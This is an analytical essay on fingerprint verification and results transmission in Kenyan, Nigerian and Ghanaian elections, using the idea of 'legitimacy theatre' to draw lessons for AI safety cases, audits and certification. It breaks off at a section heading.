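# When technical safeguards become legitimacy theatre: election technology in Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana, and its lessons for AI safety assurance

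## What legitimacy theatre means, and how elections and AI assurance work

Over the past fifteen years, Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana have added digital equipment to elections that still run on paper ballots. Machines compare a voter's fingerprint or face with the register, and electronic systems transmit results from polling stations for the national total. Each country's electoral commission bought this equipment to prevent cheating and to convince voters that nobody had cheated. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems likewise have to make their systems safe and give regulators, customers and the public some reason to believe it. A measure can succeed at either of these tasks and fail at the other, and both have happened in Kenya.

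In August 2022 William Ruto narrowly beat Raila Odinga for the presidency. Officials at each polling station scanned the signed form that recorded the count, and Kenya's electoral commission, the IEBC, put the images on a public website so that anyone could add up the results. ELOG (2022), a coalition of Kenyan observer groups, reported that over 99% of the scanned forms went online, much better than two rehearsals had suggested, although it was alarmed by the chaos at the national tallying centre. Observers from the Carter Center (2022) found several security weaknesses in the technology but no evidence that anyone had exploited them to change the outcome. Eight months later, only 48% of the Kenyans polled by the firm TIFA said Ruto had really won, and 37% said he had not. The Star reported these figures under the headline *Majority of Kenyans believe Ruto won elections* (2023), though 48%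 is not a majority. Among people who had voted for Odinga, 71% believed that Ruto had lost, according to Nairobi News.

Kenya's election equipment failed in 2013, but people went on believing in it. *Digital dilemmas* (Cheeseman, Lynch and Willis, 2018) reports that the electronic kits for identifying voters broke down at some point in the day in over half of polling stations, and that a server overload stopped the transmission of results. Opposition supporters lost confidence in that election, but their leaders demanded better machines rather than a return to paper. The commission bought a new system for 2017. In *The (un)making of electoral transparency through technology* (Passanti and Pommerolle, 2022), an election official says that trust in the commission then rose to almost 70%, from 33% at the previous election, months before the new machines were used on a polling day. A national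 Ipsos survey is firmer evidence than one official's figure. In October 2017, about a month after the Supreme Court had annulled that year's presidential vote, 58% of respondents agreed that elections with digital technology are "always more free and fair".

### Theatre, fraud, failure and reassurance

A safeguard is a technical or procedural measure meant to prevent or reveal a specified harm. Assurance is the evidence and argument used to show others that they can rely on a system or its safeguards. A safeguard or assurance is legitimacy theatre when someone uses its visible presence to justify trust that its evidence does not support, whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

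Legitimacy theatre depends on a gap between a claim and its evidence, so public disbelief does not turn a sound measure into theatre. Kenya's 2022 website of scanned forms did what the commission said it would do, so it would not be theatre even if voters distrusted it. If a commission cited its fingerprint scanners as proof of an honest count, that would be theatre even if every scanner worked perfectly, because scanning voters at the door does not affect what happens to the ballots afterwards.

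Fraud requires intent to deceive, as when an official alters a results form, but legitimacy theatre can arise even when everyone involved sincerely believes in the equipment. Legitimacy theatre can still make fraud easier. Cheeseman and colleagues argue that Kenya's opposition trusted the technology in 2013 and so paid too little attention to recruiting party agents, who watch the voting and counting for each candidate. The opposition had no agents in over 10% of polling stations, and when the machines failed it struggled to find evidence for its claims of rigging. Money lost to middlemen and the difficulty of finding agents in the other side's strongholds also contributed to the shortage.

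A server crash is a technical failure, and it misleads nobody if the commission admits it and explains how it will establish the result without the server. It becomes theatre when officials keep citing the broken system as grounds for confidence.

Honest reassurance is the hardest of these to tell apart from theatre, and the security technologist Bruce Schneier, who popularised the phrase "security theater", later took a milder view of such theatre. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes a maternity ward that fitted newborn babies with radio tags, which set off an alarm if anyone carried a baby through the door. About 233 infants had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, with some four million births a year, so each baby's risk was already about 1 in 375,000 and the tags could hardly reduce it. Schneier thought that hospitals used them mainly to calm mothers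 whose babies the doctors kept taking away for tests, and he now conceded that this had some value. People sometimes feel less safe than they are, and an inexpensive measure that corrects the feeling helps them to act sensibly. He made the same argument about tamper-resistant medicine packaging, which a poisoner with a syringe can defeat, and about the soldiers who stood in American airports with unloaded guns after the attacks of September 2001.

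The concession applies only if people's feeling of safety ends up close to the real risk, and Schneier added that politicians and companies usually use theatre to push it well past that point. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, an account of a talk he gave on the subject, records an objection from the audience that even if the feeling is accurate at first, people will stay reassured when the danger later grows, and so underestimate it.

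Schneier distinguishes being secure from feeling secure, but his definitions of security theatre vary. In 2007 it meant security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure", which includes a hospital's infant tag with a working alarm. In a later passage, quoted in Mother Jones' *Security Theater* (2009), it meant measures that reassure people without improving their security at all, such as photo identity checks in office lobbies, which excludes the tag. Judging the claim made for a measure, rather than the measure itself, avoids this difficulty. For example, a hospital that gave parents the abduction figures along with the tag would be reassuring them honestly.

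His method is also hard to apply to elections because it requires a known risk. Nobody has reliable figures on how often officials falsify results in a given country, so nobody can calculate how confident voters should feel. Voters may also hear candidates claim that a safeguard is fake, whereas the mothers in the ward had no rival party disputing the tags.

### Why organisations adopt measures that may not work

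Schneier wrote mostly about how a measure affects its audience. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) had earlier asked why organisations adopt such measures. They argued that society comes to regard certain departments, procedures and technical systems as the proper way to do things, and that an organisation gains legitimacy and resources by adopting them, whether or not they help. The usual explanation had been that these structures coordinate work efficiently. Meyer and Rowan called the shared beliefs behind them "myths", meaning that people take them for granted, whether or not they are true. Their examples included technologies. They wrote that, apart from any gain in efficiency, accepted techniques "establish an organization as appropriate, rational, and modern", and that using them protects it from charges of negligence. An econometric analysis,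 they noted, may improve a company's standing with investors even if nobody has read, understood or believed it.

An organisation in this position has to look proper and get its work done, and the two often conflict. Meyer and Rowan call the common response decoupling. The organisation keeps its formal structure on display, lets daily practice diverge from it, and avoids collecting information that would expose the difference. In their example, hospitals count treatments and try to ignore cure rates. Inspection becomes a formality, because a real inspection would imply that somebody might not be doing the job. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because checking is troublesome for them too.

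Legitimacy theatre can therefore arise without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan argued that the confidence such ceremony produces is "in no way fraudulent", since it can commit staff to making things work behind the scenes, and they declined to say whether decoupled organisations do worse overall. Their article offers propositions and illustrations but leaves the testing to later researchers. One proposition is that organisations maximise their legitimacy by adopting approved structures. This fits the rise in trust after Kenya bought new equipment, but fits poorly with the court's later annulment of the election. The theory works best where outsiders are content not to inspect an organisation closely. A losing candidate has a strong reason to inspect an election, and an election, unlike a school, produces a number that other people can try to reproduce.

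In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power traced the spread of auditing in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services, and described audits as "rituals of verification". He argued that auditors often examine an organisation's system for controlling its work rather than the work itself, and that organisations learn to produce the records auditors need. In his account, audits reassure whoever ordered them, and when a scandal follows, the usual response is to order more audits.

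Power's account of auditing as ritual is awkward for anyone relying on outside checks, because the check can become part of the display. It is also too sweeping. Some audits find problems and force changes, and the word "ritual" doesn't distinguish them from empty ones. Critics pressed Power on how the effects he described persist and change over time. Power (2024) replies in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* with a model in which the audit trail shapes an organisation while people are building the trail. This moves the question from audits in general to particular records and who makes them.

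### An election, step by step

Elections in the three countries follow much the same steps, though the names and machines differ. Passanti and Pommerolle observed Kenya's 2017 election from training sessions to polling day, and their account is detailed enough to follow one vote through the system.

Some months before an election, officials record each voter's name, date of birth and fingerprints. The electoral commission's computers compile the entries into a national register, which is supposed to contain no duplicates or invented people. The commission then divides the register by polling station, loads each part onto a tablet and prints it on paper.

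On polling day, officials use biometric verification, in which a tablet scans the voter's finger and checks for a match. If the tablet does not work, an official finds the voter in the printed register and compares the voter's face with their identity document. This is a fallback procedure, meaning whatever officials may do when the technology fails. The voter then marks paper ballots by hand and drops them into boxes. Kenyans fill in six ballots of different colours, one for the president and five for other offices.

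When the poll closes, the presiding officer, who runs the polling station, counts the ballots by hand and aloud in front of the party agents. The officer writes the totals on a results form and signs it along with others present. Kenya's form for the presidential election is Form 34A, Nigeria's is the EC8A, and Ghanaians call theirs the pink sheet. Much of the argument about election technology concerns this form, because agents from rival parties saw it being filled in while the ballots were still on the table.

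The next step is to transmit the results. In 2017 each Kenyan presiding officer typed the presidential figures into the tablet and photographed the form. The send button appeared only after the photograph was attached. The country had 40,883 polling stations, 290 constituency centres and a national tallying centre in Nairobi, where the typed figures appeared live on a giant screen. The commission was to publish the photographs on its website so that anyone could compare them with the typed figures.

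Officials at the tallying centres add up the results, and the head of the commission declares a winner. In Kenya in 2022, the Carter Center explains, the legally binding result came from paper forms that officials carried to the tallying centres, while the scans served as a check on them. Under that arrangement, a transmission failure does not change anybody's vote, but it removes the means for people outside the commission to spot a change.

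### Safety cases, audits and certification

AI has no equivalent of the hand count in front of rival parties. A company that develops an AI model trains it, tests it, adds safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests, and puts it on sale. Outsiders see little of this, so they depend on assurance, mainly safety cases, audits and certificates.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in the nuclear, railway and offshore oil industries wrote them long before AI developers did. A developer might claim that a chatbot will not give a novice useful help in making a nerve agent, and support the claim with trials in which novices tried to get it. The argument covers only the setting it describes, so the developer needs a new one if it removes the chatbot's filters or connects the model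 to laboratory equipment. The party that writes a safety case is normally the one that wants to go ahead, so the value of the case as a safeguard depends heavily on who reads it and whether that reader can refuse approval.

An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria by someone other than those who built or run it. An auditor of an AI developer might test the model directly, read internal records, or interview staff to find out whether they followed the company's safety policy. These are all called audits, but they yield quite different evidence. Confirming that staff filled in a risk assessment gives little evidence of whether the assessment was right, a weakness Power described in hospitals and universities.

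Certification is a formal statement that a product or management system meets a standard. It usually comes from an accredited body, meaning one whose competence a further authority has examined. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for management systems from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its work on AI. A company certified under it has shown that it has procedures for identifying and handling risks, but not how any particular model behaves. A customer who sees only the certificate may not realise this.

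### Four questions to ask of a safeguard

A survey can measure whether people trust a safeguard, but finding out whether that trust is justified requires examining the safeguard itself. The same four questions apply to a fingerprint scanner and a filter on an AI model. They also apply to assurance, where the relevant harm is that somebody relies on an unsafe system.

*Does the safeguard stop the threat it is meant for?* Biometric verification is meant to stop people from voting twice or under another name, but it can't stop an official from changing the total after the count. Cheeseman and colleagues report that in Uganda's 2016 election, biometric registration and verification generally worked, but the opposition leader was arrested during the campaign and ruling-party strongholds returned implausibly high turnouts. Similarly, a filter that blocks questions about weapons does not stop a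 thief who copies the whole AI model and runs it without the filter.

When the safeguard failed in Kenya in 2013, polling staff fell back on printed registers. The printed versions differed slightly, so it was unclear which register was definitive. A safeguard with a loose fallback gives anyone who wants to cheat a motive to break it. Similarly, when an AI developer's monitoring system goes down, the model either stops until someone repairs the monitor or keeps running unmonitored.

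*Is its use binding?* Officials may be free to skip the safeguard or ignore its results. Before the 2011 election in the Democratic Republic of Congo, an audit of the voter register found 700,000 duplicate registrations, but officials ruled that it was too late to remove them, so the audit made no difference to the election. Similarly, a safety case is not binding if the developer can release the system however weak the argument is.

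*Can a sceptic check it?* A sceptic here is someone who suspects cheating and will not take the word of the election commission, the AI developer or their suppliers. After Kenya's August 2017 vote, the opposition held a press conference and handed out what it said was a log of activity on the commission's servers. None of the journalists, analysts and observers there had the skills to tell whether it was genuine. In an Ipsos survey two months after the vote, just over half of Kenyans said that they mostly or entirely failed to understand what had happened during the counting. Checking a photograph of a results form takes far less expertise, because a party agent who signed the original can compare the two. When an AI developer publishes only a summary of its test results, its critics are in roughly the same position as those journalists, but they could rerun the tests if they had the test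 materials and access to the model.

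## Why electoral commissions bought the technology and how they presented it

Kenya turned to digital equipment after an election whose result nobody could check. About ten million Kenyans voted on 27 December 2007, when President Mwai Kibaki stood against Raila Odinga. Odinga's party had campaigned on the claim that only rigging could keep it out of power. Kibaki trailed for most of the count, but three days after the vote the electoral commission of the time declared him the winner by 231,728 votes. He took the oath in a hurry, and soldiers cleared party agents, diplomats and observers out of the national tallying centre. Violence over the next six or seven weeks killed about 1,150 people and drove some 300,000 from their homes.

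### From a disputed election to a contract

Kofi Annan, the former United Nations secretary-general, brokered a settlement that set up an inquiry under the South African judge Johann Kriegler. Its report, *The 2007 Elections in Kenya* (2008), describes how the inquiry entered each polling station's results from 19 constituencies into spreadsheets and compared the totals with the official ones. Almost all the official totals were wrong. In one constituency, the electoral commission had declared the runner-up the winner of the parliamentary seat. The errors did not consistently favour either side. Across 18 constituencies, the official figures left out about 41,700 votes for Kibaki, 28,200 for Odinga and 30,400 for the third candidate. The inquiry concluded that nobody could establish who had won.

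The inquiry, formally the Independent Review Commission, had chosen many of these constituencies because their results looked suspicious. They were therefore not a fair sample of the country, but the inquiry treated them as one. Two of its members dissented from parts of the analysis and doubted that human error explained all the discrepancies.

Some of the causes were mundane. The kits for polling stations contained no calculators, and the electoral commission had not made sure the officials it hired could do simple sums. Foreign donors had already paid for a laptop in every constituency, and in June 2007 the commission approved a plan to use the laptops to add up and send results. It dropped the plan at the last minute and went back to telephone and fax.

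Kriegler's inquiry recommended an "integrated and secure tallying and data transmission system". Constituency officials would enter the results into a computer, including the figures for every polling station, and send them to the national centre. The electoral commission would publish running totals as they arrived. The inquiry also wanted ample time to check provisional results before anyone declared them final, and noted that most countries allow one to two weeks. To repair the voter register, it proposed adding people automatically when they received a national identity card. Many of its other recommendations concerned people and institutions. It wanted Kenya to replace or radically reform the electoral commission, train its staff properly, set up a special court for election disputes and stop local supporters from keeping rival parties' agents out of polling stations.

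Kenya therefore had expert backing for electronic results transmission, but the fingerprint equipment went beyond what the Kriegler inquiry had asked for. The equipment did address a problem the inquiry had found. The register still listed some 1.2 million dead people, and some polling stations had reported 100% turnout, which the inquiry took as a sign of ballot-stuffing.

An interim electoral commission took over after the inquiry. According to the ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, its tasks included creating a new voter register and a modern system for transmitting and tallying results. A Kenyan firm, Next Technology Limited, built the first transmission system, which the interim commission tried out in the 2010 referendum on a new constitution. In 2011 parliament allowed the permanent commission, the IEBC, to use whatever technology it considered appropriate. Passanti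 and Pommerolle argue that this left technicians and private suppliers to decide what transparency would mean in practice. They also found that the previous commission's computer staff had considered a system for transmitting results in 2002, before the crisis.

In Kenya, government and opposition both supported the technology. Before the 2017 election, members of parliament from both sides voted for an "integrated electronic electoral system" proposed jointly by committees from the rival parties. The opposition also wanted to rule out a return to paper if the machines failed, but the government disagreed and prevailed. Passanti and Pommerolle write that African heads of state sometimes use such purchases to present their governments as modern, while Kenya's opposition distrusted the commission and hoped that machines would leave its officials less room to cheat.

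Much of the money and advice came from abroad, sometimes with conditions. For the 2013 election, Canada offered to help Kenya secure loans for the equipment if it bought from an approved company under Canadian supervision. A committee of Kenya's parliament later asked the attorney general to recover a brokerage fee of 305 million shillings paid to a Canadian state corporation. In 2017 the United Nations Development Programme ran a US$24 million fund to support the election. Before the 2007 vote, IFES, a non-profit organisation that advises electoral commissions, had proposed a computer program for handling results. It then submitted reform proposals to Kriegler's inquiry, helped to build the 2013 transmission system and trained staff for 2017. An adviser involved for so long has useful experience but is poorly placed to judge whether a country should have bought the equipment at all.

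Each failure led to a new purchase. In 2013 one company supplied the registration kits and another the identification kits, while Kenya's electoral commission developed the transmission system with several partners. Officials blamed the breakdowns on having too many suppliers, so for 2017 the commission bought a single tablet for all three jobs from the French company Safran Morpho, without competitive bidding and at an estimated cost of over €40 million. For 2022 it switched to Smartmatic. By then 41,000 of the 45,000 tablets from 2017 still worked, according to Privacy International's *Election Technology in Kenya*, and Smartmatic supplied 14,100 more and new software for all of them. The paper also mentions reports that the French company, by then called IDEMIA, refused to hand over voters' data until the commission paid its outstanding bills. The two sides settled out of court, but the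 dispute shows how much a commission can depend on a former supplier.

### Ghana and Nigeria

Ghana introduced biometric registration and verification in 2012, after persistent complaints that its voter register was inaccurate. It started from a better position than Kenya because its electoral commission was assertive and independent, and the chair, Kwadwo Afari-Gyan, had overseen elections that brought each of the two main parties to power. The commission had also introduced transparent ballot boxes, a simple measure that raised public confidence.

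Some of the machines failed on polling day in 2012, but Cheeseman and colleagues found that candidates, officials and donors did not question the value of the technology. One former member of parliament said he was praying for electronic voting next, mistakenly believing he had seen it in Britain, where people vote on paper. The commission then improved its training and procedures, partly because the courts ordered it to, and the equipment caused far fewer problems in 2016. Complaints about the register continued. Before the 2016 election, the opposition argued that foreigners were on it. Fingerprints could not settle that dispute, because they can show that a person has registered only once but not that the person is Ghanaian.

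In Nigeria, biometric voter cards were the most visible part of the 2015 election. Commonwealth observers called the cards "a major factor in enhancing the integrity of the electoral process", and others credited digital technology with the peaceful transfer of power that year. Cheeseman and colleagues think these claims are overblown, because most of the machines meant to read the cards and check fingerprints did not work reliably. They also point out that no equipment could give the chair of INEC, the national commission, control over some of its most important posts, because Nigeria's president appoints the officials who coordinate the election in each state.

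### Faith, contracts and what else the money could buy

Cheeseman and colleagues asked why more countries were adopting election technology even as evidence of its limits accumulated. Part of their answer is "fetishization", which means crediting a device with powers it does not have, such as the power to make a dishonest official honest. Suppliers encourage this belief, and one large company sponsored a council of retired election officials to promote digital elections. Cheeseman and colleagues think such marketing exploits existing enthusiasm, since many voters had seen mobile phones change their lives. An experienced election observer told them that donors and opposition leaders were "desperate for something – anything – to fix the process".

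They also blame rent-seeking, the use of public contracts for private gain. Computers, phones and accessories for Kenya's 2013 election cost an estimated US$120 million, or about US$10 for each voter. Contracts of that size tempt officials to take kickbacks and donor governments to favour companies from their own countries. Corruption can also damage the election, because an unqualified company may win the contract, or the commission may have to repeat the tender and receive the equipment too late to test it. Cheeseman and colleagues warn against exaggerating the role of rent-seeking, since many countries have introduced the technology without a scandal. Rent-seeking also cannot explain why opposition parties, which do not award the contracts, have insisted on the machines. Faith in the technology, or distrust of the people running the election, explains their demands better.

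The third part of the argument is opportunity cost, or what a country gives up by spending money and attention on machines. Kenya's main coalition of domestic observers had about 17,000 people in the field in 2007, and its successor had just over 7,000 in 2013. The number of polling stations also rose, so the ratio fell from roughly six observers for every ten stations to about two. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, donors paid for digital registration before the 2011 election, and the European Union sent 112 observers, down from 300 in 2006.

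Cheeseman and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation in the Congolese figures does not prove causation, but they find it strongly suggestive that the pattern appears in several countries. Donor officials working in Kenya and Zimbabwe also told them that, with a fixed budget, expensive equipment left less money for observers. In Kenya, however, the public justification for the cut in observers was that a smaller team would be better organised, after an often chaotic observation in 2007. Fewer observers can still check a national total if they go to randomly chosen polling stations, although they will deter less cheating at the stations where nobody is watching.

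It is harder to show that the money would have done more good elsewhere. In an interview for Stokel-Walker's *How Good Tech Can Make Bad Elections*, Cheeseman said that US$5 million spent on opposition party agents would be as effective as US$30 million of technology. He gave no data, and he admitted that donors would struggle to fund agents because funding them would look like an attempt to change the government. Buying machines for an electoral commission seems neutral, which helps explain why donors prefer it. Michael Yard of IFES, who had advised on elections in more than 50 countries, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen a single good use of election technology. Yard had criticised Kenya's reliance on paper forms before the 2007 vote and had urged the commission to send provisional results by mobile phone, so he was not hostile to technology in general.

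### The case for a biometric register

The best argument for the equipment is its use in registration, where a computer can compare each new fingerprint with those already in the register and flag anyone who has signed up twice. Clerks with paper lists can hardly do this for millions of people. Registration also lasts for weeks, so a broken machine does less damage than on polling day, and one kit can serve a large area. Cheeseman and colleagues accept that biometric registration improved the rolls in Kenya and Nigeria, and they describe Kenya's register for 2013 as apparently more transparent than any before it.

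The old method was not cheap either. Kenya's two registration drives in 2007 cost nearly 2.2 billion shillings, and each registration centre signed up about one new voter a day. The cost of biometric registration varies widely. It was about US$9 a person in Nigeria and US$20 in Afghanistan.

Some of the benefit of biometric registration comes simply from compiling a new register, which leaves out people who died before it opened, even if clerks compile it on paper. Fingerprints help with duplicates, but only if someone runs the comparison and removes the names it finds. In Somaliland in 2008, people reportedly registered several times openly despite the biometric equipment. A government can also use registration against its opponents. In Mozambique in 2014, the authorities sent poor equipment and badly trained teams to opposition areas. Kriegler's proposal to use the national identity card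 would have avoided a separate registration drive, but members of some marginalised communities had difficulty getting the cards.

A broader defence of the spending is that it could prevent another crisis. Passanti and Pommerolle cite the economists Gelb and Diofasi (2016) on whether election technology can keep a bitterly contested vote from turning violent. The violence after Kenya's 2007 election killed people and destroyed property worth billions of shillings, so US$120 million would be a reasonable price for a good chance of preventing a repeat. Kenya's later elections were less violent, but the country had also adopted a new constitution and replaced its electoral commission, and Privacy International considers the technology's contribution hard to establish.

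### How Kenya presented the machines to the public

The IEBC and Safran Morpho spent much of the run-up to the 2017 election showing people the new tablets. For a month in May and June, staff took them to polling stations across the country, where voters scanned a finger to see their own details. Voters could find mistakes in the register this way, but staff told Passanti and Pommerolle that the exercise was also meant to "get people to interact with the technology". On 9 June the commission invited about eighty people, mostly from non-governmental organisations, to a Nairobi hotel, where they watched a demonstration of the whole process, from registering a voter to collecting the results.

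Passanti and Pommerolle argue that the organisers made the system seem open by showing each audience a simple part of it while keeping its inner workings out of sight. Manuals and instructors likewise taught election officials how to operate the tablet but not how the system worked. Presiding officers may not need to know more than that, but when Passanti and Pommerolle watched a retraining session that October, many officers were still unsure of the tablets and wanted to hand them over to computer specialists.

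The most important demonstration was a rehearsal of the results transmission on 2 August, six days before the vote. The commission held it at the national tallying centre in front of diplomats, party representatives and observers, and Kenyans could watch on television. The commission had postponed it from 31 July after police found the body of Chris Msando, its head of technology, that day. Safran Morpho's Kenyan employees ran the rehearsal, with French colleagues helping behind the scenes. The live tally showed some extra votes for President Uhuru Kenyatta, which the media did not report. Afterwards a member of the commission's technology advisory committee whispered to the researchers that the commission's own technicians could not run the system without Msando. This is one unnamed person's opinion, though others standing nearby nodded.

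Kriegler's inquiry had criticised the lack of a rehearsal in 2007, saying that a rehearsal should test whether staff had understood their training and whether the procedures worked, so that managers could change them. Six days left the IEBC little time to change anything. A successful demonstration can also give false assurance if the settings change before polling day. In testing, the tablets would not send figures without a photograph of the results form. On polling day, according to Privacy International, a configuration mistake allowed presiding officers to send the figures alone.

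The company told Passanti and Pommerolle that it revealed so little because its contract did not include passing its technical knowledge to the commission, and because it feared that publishing details would lead to endless lawsuits and make the system impossible to deploy. That fear was understandable in a country where politicians regularly take election disputes to court. But the secrecy meant that the people with most reason to suspect the system had to rely on the supplier's account of how it worked.

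### Buying for 2027

Kenya votes again on 10 August 2027, and the IEBC began looking for a supplier a year ahead, according to Thiongó and Odongo in *IEBC kicks off tendering process for election technology amid intense political scrutiny*. *Kenya: IEBC Opens Major Tenders for Election Technology* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that it opened two international tenders, one for the electronic election management system and its hardware, and one for ballot papers, the voter register and the official results forms. The election will therefore still depend heavily on paper.

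Galadirel Investments challenged the technology tender, and in early September the public procurement review board ordered the commission to correct and republish it. The board found fault with the technical standards, the scoring of bids and the requirements for foreign bidders, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: IEBC Ordered to Rectify, Republish Kiems Kit Tender* (2026). The same board had annulled the first attempt to buy equipment for the 2022 election. The commission announced the winning bidder to supply equipment for that election on 3 November 2021, about nine months before the vote.

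By mid-November 2026 the commission had six bids, ranging from US$11.5 million to US$171.8 million (Diarra, *Kenya Election Tender Bids Range to US$172M*, 2026). The wide range may mean that the companies understood the requirements differently, and it will make whichever price the commission accepts easy to attack. The former attorney general Justin Muturi warned the commission against abandoning the competition and buying directly from one company, arguing that with six bidders it had a choice of suppliers (Gitonga, *Muturi warns IEBC against shortcuts in Sh22.3bn election technology tender*). Safran Morpho had won its 2017 contract without competition, and the opposition later used the company's role against the commission.

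Rigathi Gachagua, a former deputy president of Kenya, has accused the electoral commission of plotting to rig the 2027 election through a "digital voting system" from a South Korean company, as Nyarangi reports in *Gachagua challenges IEBC tender for 2027 election technology kits*. The description is misleading because Kenyans will mark paper ballots, which the commission is buying under a separate tender.

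## Checking voters' identity by fingerprint: Ghana's machines and what happened when they failed

Fingerprint machines, which check a voter's finger against the register, are the part of election technology that voters use themselves. Ghana first used them nationwide on 7 December 2012, and they broke down at about a fifth of polling stations. *Biometric Identification Machine Failure and Electoral Fraud* (Golden, Ofosu and Sonnet, 2021) draws on an experiment with election observers that happened to cover the same election. Its data make Ghana the best case for studying why such machines fail and who benefits.

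### How a machine recognises a finger

Biometric verification begins with enrolment, months before the vote. Ghana registered its whole electorate afresh over six weeks in spring 2012, and officials scanned all ten of each person's fingers. Software turns a scan into a template, a record of features such as the points where ridges end or divide. On polling day the machine scans a finger again, makes a new template and scores how closely it matches the stored one. Two scans of the same finger always differ a little, for example because the skin is dry or dirty or the voter presses at a different angle. Whoever configures the machine therefore sets a threshold, and the machine accepts anyone whose score reaches it.

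A false rejection happens when a genuine voter scores below the threshold, and a false acceptance happens when someone else scores above it. Raising the threshold produces more false rejections and fewer false acceptances. *The Fidelity of Errors* (2018), an essay on biometrics in African elections, argues that the right setting depends on which mistake would do more harm. False acceptances let through some of the fraud the machines were bought to stop, while false rejections prevent eligible people from voting.

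Small error rates matter at national scale. Suppose that 26,000 polling stations, roughly Ghana's number in 2012, each have 500 voters, and that the machines falsely reject 2% of them. That would be ten people at each station and 260,000 across the country, whom officials must either turn away or let through by another route. In 2012 President John Mahama beat his main rival by about 326,000 votes and passed the 50% he needed to avoid a second round by only about 77,000. Rejected voters would not all support the same candidate, but old people and manual workers would be overrepresented among them because their fingerprints are more often worn.

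If one in every 1,000 people who came to vote were an impostor, there would be 13,000 impostors. Even if the machines caught them all, they would also reject about 20 genuine voters for each impostor. A defender of the machines could fairly answer that many more impostors would come if nobody checked, and no one can count the people the machines deterred.

Letting voters try more fingers reduces failures. If each finger failed 2% of the time and the failures were unrelated, only 0.04% of voters would fail with two fingers, or about 5,200 people in the example. But farm work that wears down one fingertip probably wears down the others too. Each further attempt also gives an impostor another chance of being matched by mistake.

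Searching a register for duplicates is harder than checking a voter at the polling station. There, an official scans the barcode on the voter's card to call up one record, and the machine compares the voter's finger with it. To find people who enrolled twice, a computer has to compare everyone with everyone else. For 14 million voters that means about 98 trillion pairs, so a system that wrongly matched just one pair in a billion would flag 98,000 of them. People then have to review the matches. In Ghana the search found 8,000 double registrations, of which reviewers judged 6,000 deliberate and the rest technical errors, according to Kujenga Amani's *Ghana’s Elections 2012*, by Linda Darkwa. The equipment also recorded that some registrations took place after midnight or on days when the teams were not working, which exposed collusion between commission staff and members of the public.

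### "No verification, no vote"

The regulations for the 2012 election required every voter to pass the fingerprint check, a rule Ghanaians knew as "no verification, no vote". Less than three weeks before polling day, Afari-Gyan, the commission's chair, announced that voting would stop wherever a machine broke down. He argued that this would protect the election's credibility and avoid confrontations, according to Biometric Update's *In Ghana, a non-working verification machine means no voting*. The main opposition party, the New Patriotic Party (NPP), had called for the machines as a way to stop people from voting more than once. The governing National Democratic Congress (NDC) had complained that they would make voting cumbersome.

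A strict rule removes the motive for sabotage that a loose fallback creates, but Ghana's rule dealt with only one of the two ways the check could fail. If a machine broke down, officials could adjourn the poll until the next day, or for up to seven days if the next day was impractical. If a working machine rejected a genuine voter, that voter had no other way to vote. The Commonwealth Observer Group called the requirement stringent, because the register and the voter's card both carried a photograph that officials could have compared with the voter's face.

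### Polling day

Officials compared the photographs only as a step before the fingerprint check. The machine flashed green and announced "verified", or flashed red and announced "rejected". After a rejection, officials tried the voter's other fingers. If those failed too, they told the voter to wash their hands and come back. This worked for farmers in the Western Region, according to the Commonwealth observers, but elderly women in the Northern Region had more trouble. At Aburi, in the Eastern Region, the observers heard that the machines had rejected 158 people, who could not vote even though they showed their cards.

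Nobody measured the national rate of false rejection. In the Ashanti Region, the Commonwealth observers found an average of one failure at each polling station they visited, far below the ten in the example above. *Risky Election, Vulnerable Technology* cites reports that the machines rejected people who practise slash-and-burn farming, and argues that the technology is inherently discriminatory. At a minimum, the threshold places the burden of errors on particular groups, even when nobody intends it.

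The African Union's observers found that other voters were in the register but missing from the machine. Mistakes at enrolment can cause similar problems. Debrah, Effah and Owusu-Mensah (2018), in *Does the use of a biometric system guarantee an acceptable election's outcome?*, report that some registration staff had failed to save people's details on the computer. Adjusting the threshold cannot help a voter who has no stored template.

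The breakdowns had more ordinary causes: the machines overheated and their batteries ran down. The commission had sent one machine with spare AA batteries to every polling station and had another 7,500 machines in reserve. Staff were supposed to change the batteries every five hours but did not always do so. People told Debrah and colleagues that some staff took the batteries out from curiosity and others forgot to bring the spares. Golden and colleagues cite reports that changing the batteries made machines freeze for at least two hours.

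The commission had some warning from registration that spring, when scanners overheated in direct sunlight and went blank. When Debrah and colleagues surveyed people in 2016 and 2017, 69% said the equipment could not run for more than four hours at a stretch. That percentage relies on old memories, but Darkwa also thought the commission could have avoided much of the trouble by learning from registration.

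On polling day President Mahama, himself a candidate, asked the commission to let people with valid voter cards vote even if the machine did not recognise them. MyJoyOnline (2012) reported him saying it was unfair for people to lose their vote because of a piece of equipment. The NPP accused him of interfering, and the commission refused his request. Mahama had identified a real injustice, but changing the rule during voting at one candidate's request would have been hard to defend to his opponents, especially as some polling stations had already turned people away.

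That evening the commission told officials to resume voting the next day wherever machine failures had left people waiting, and to arrange for the police to guard the ballot boxes overnight. The order did not help anyone whose fingerprints a working machine had rejected, according to Graphic Online's *Mahama to address media on Saturday* (2012). Commonwealth observers reported that voting continued on 8 December at 431 polling stations, or 1.65% of the total. Voting went well that day, but the observers found that the commission was unclear about how it had chosen these stations, and that staff had to improvise the overnight security because no procedure existed.

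Far more polling stations than 431 had breakdowns. The Coalition of Domestic Election Observers (CODEO), Ghana's main domestic observer group, reported them at about 19% of polling stations, which would be nearly 5,000 nationwide. At most of these, staff must have got a machine working again or let people vote without one, but nobody knows how many did which. Debrah and colleagues found that officials followed the commission's order unevenly. They adjourned the poll in Dome-Kwabenya, an NPP stronghold in Accra, but carried on until dawn in Tamale Central, an NDC stronghold. The NPP saw this as manipulation. It also complained of widespread voting without verification, but the Supreme Court of Ghana rejected that claim by five votes to four (*In re Presidential Election Petition*, 2014).

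Breakdowns also weakened a safeguard against ballot stuffing. Each machine counted the voters it had verified, and a ballot box was not supposed to contain more papers than that. The Commonwealth observers reported that replacing or resetting a machine lost the true total, which led to disagreements at the count.

### What happened when somebody was watching

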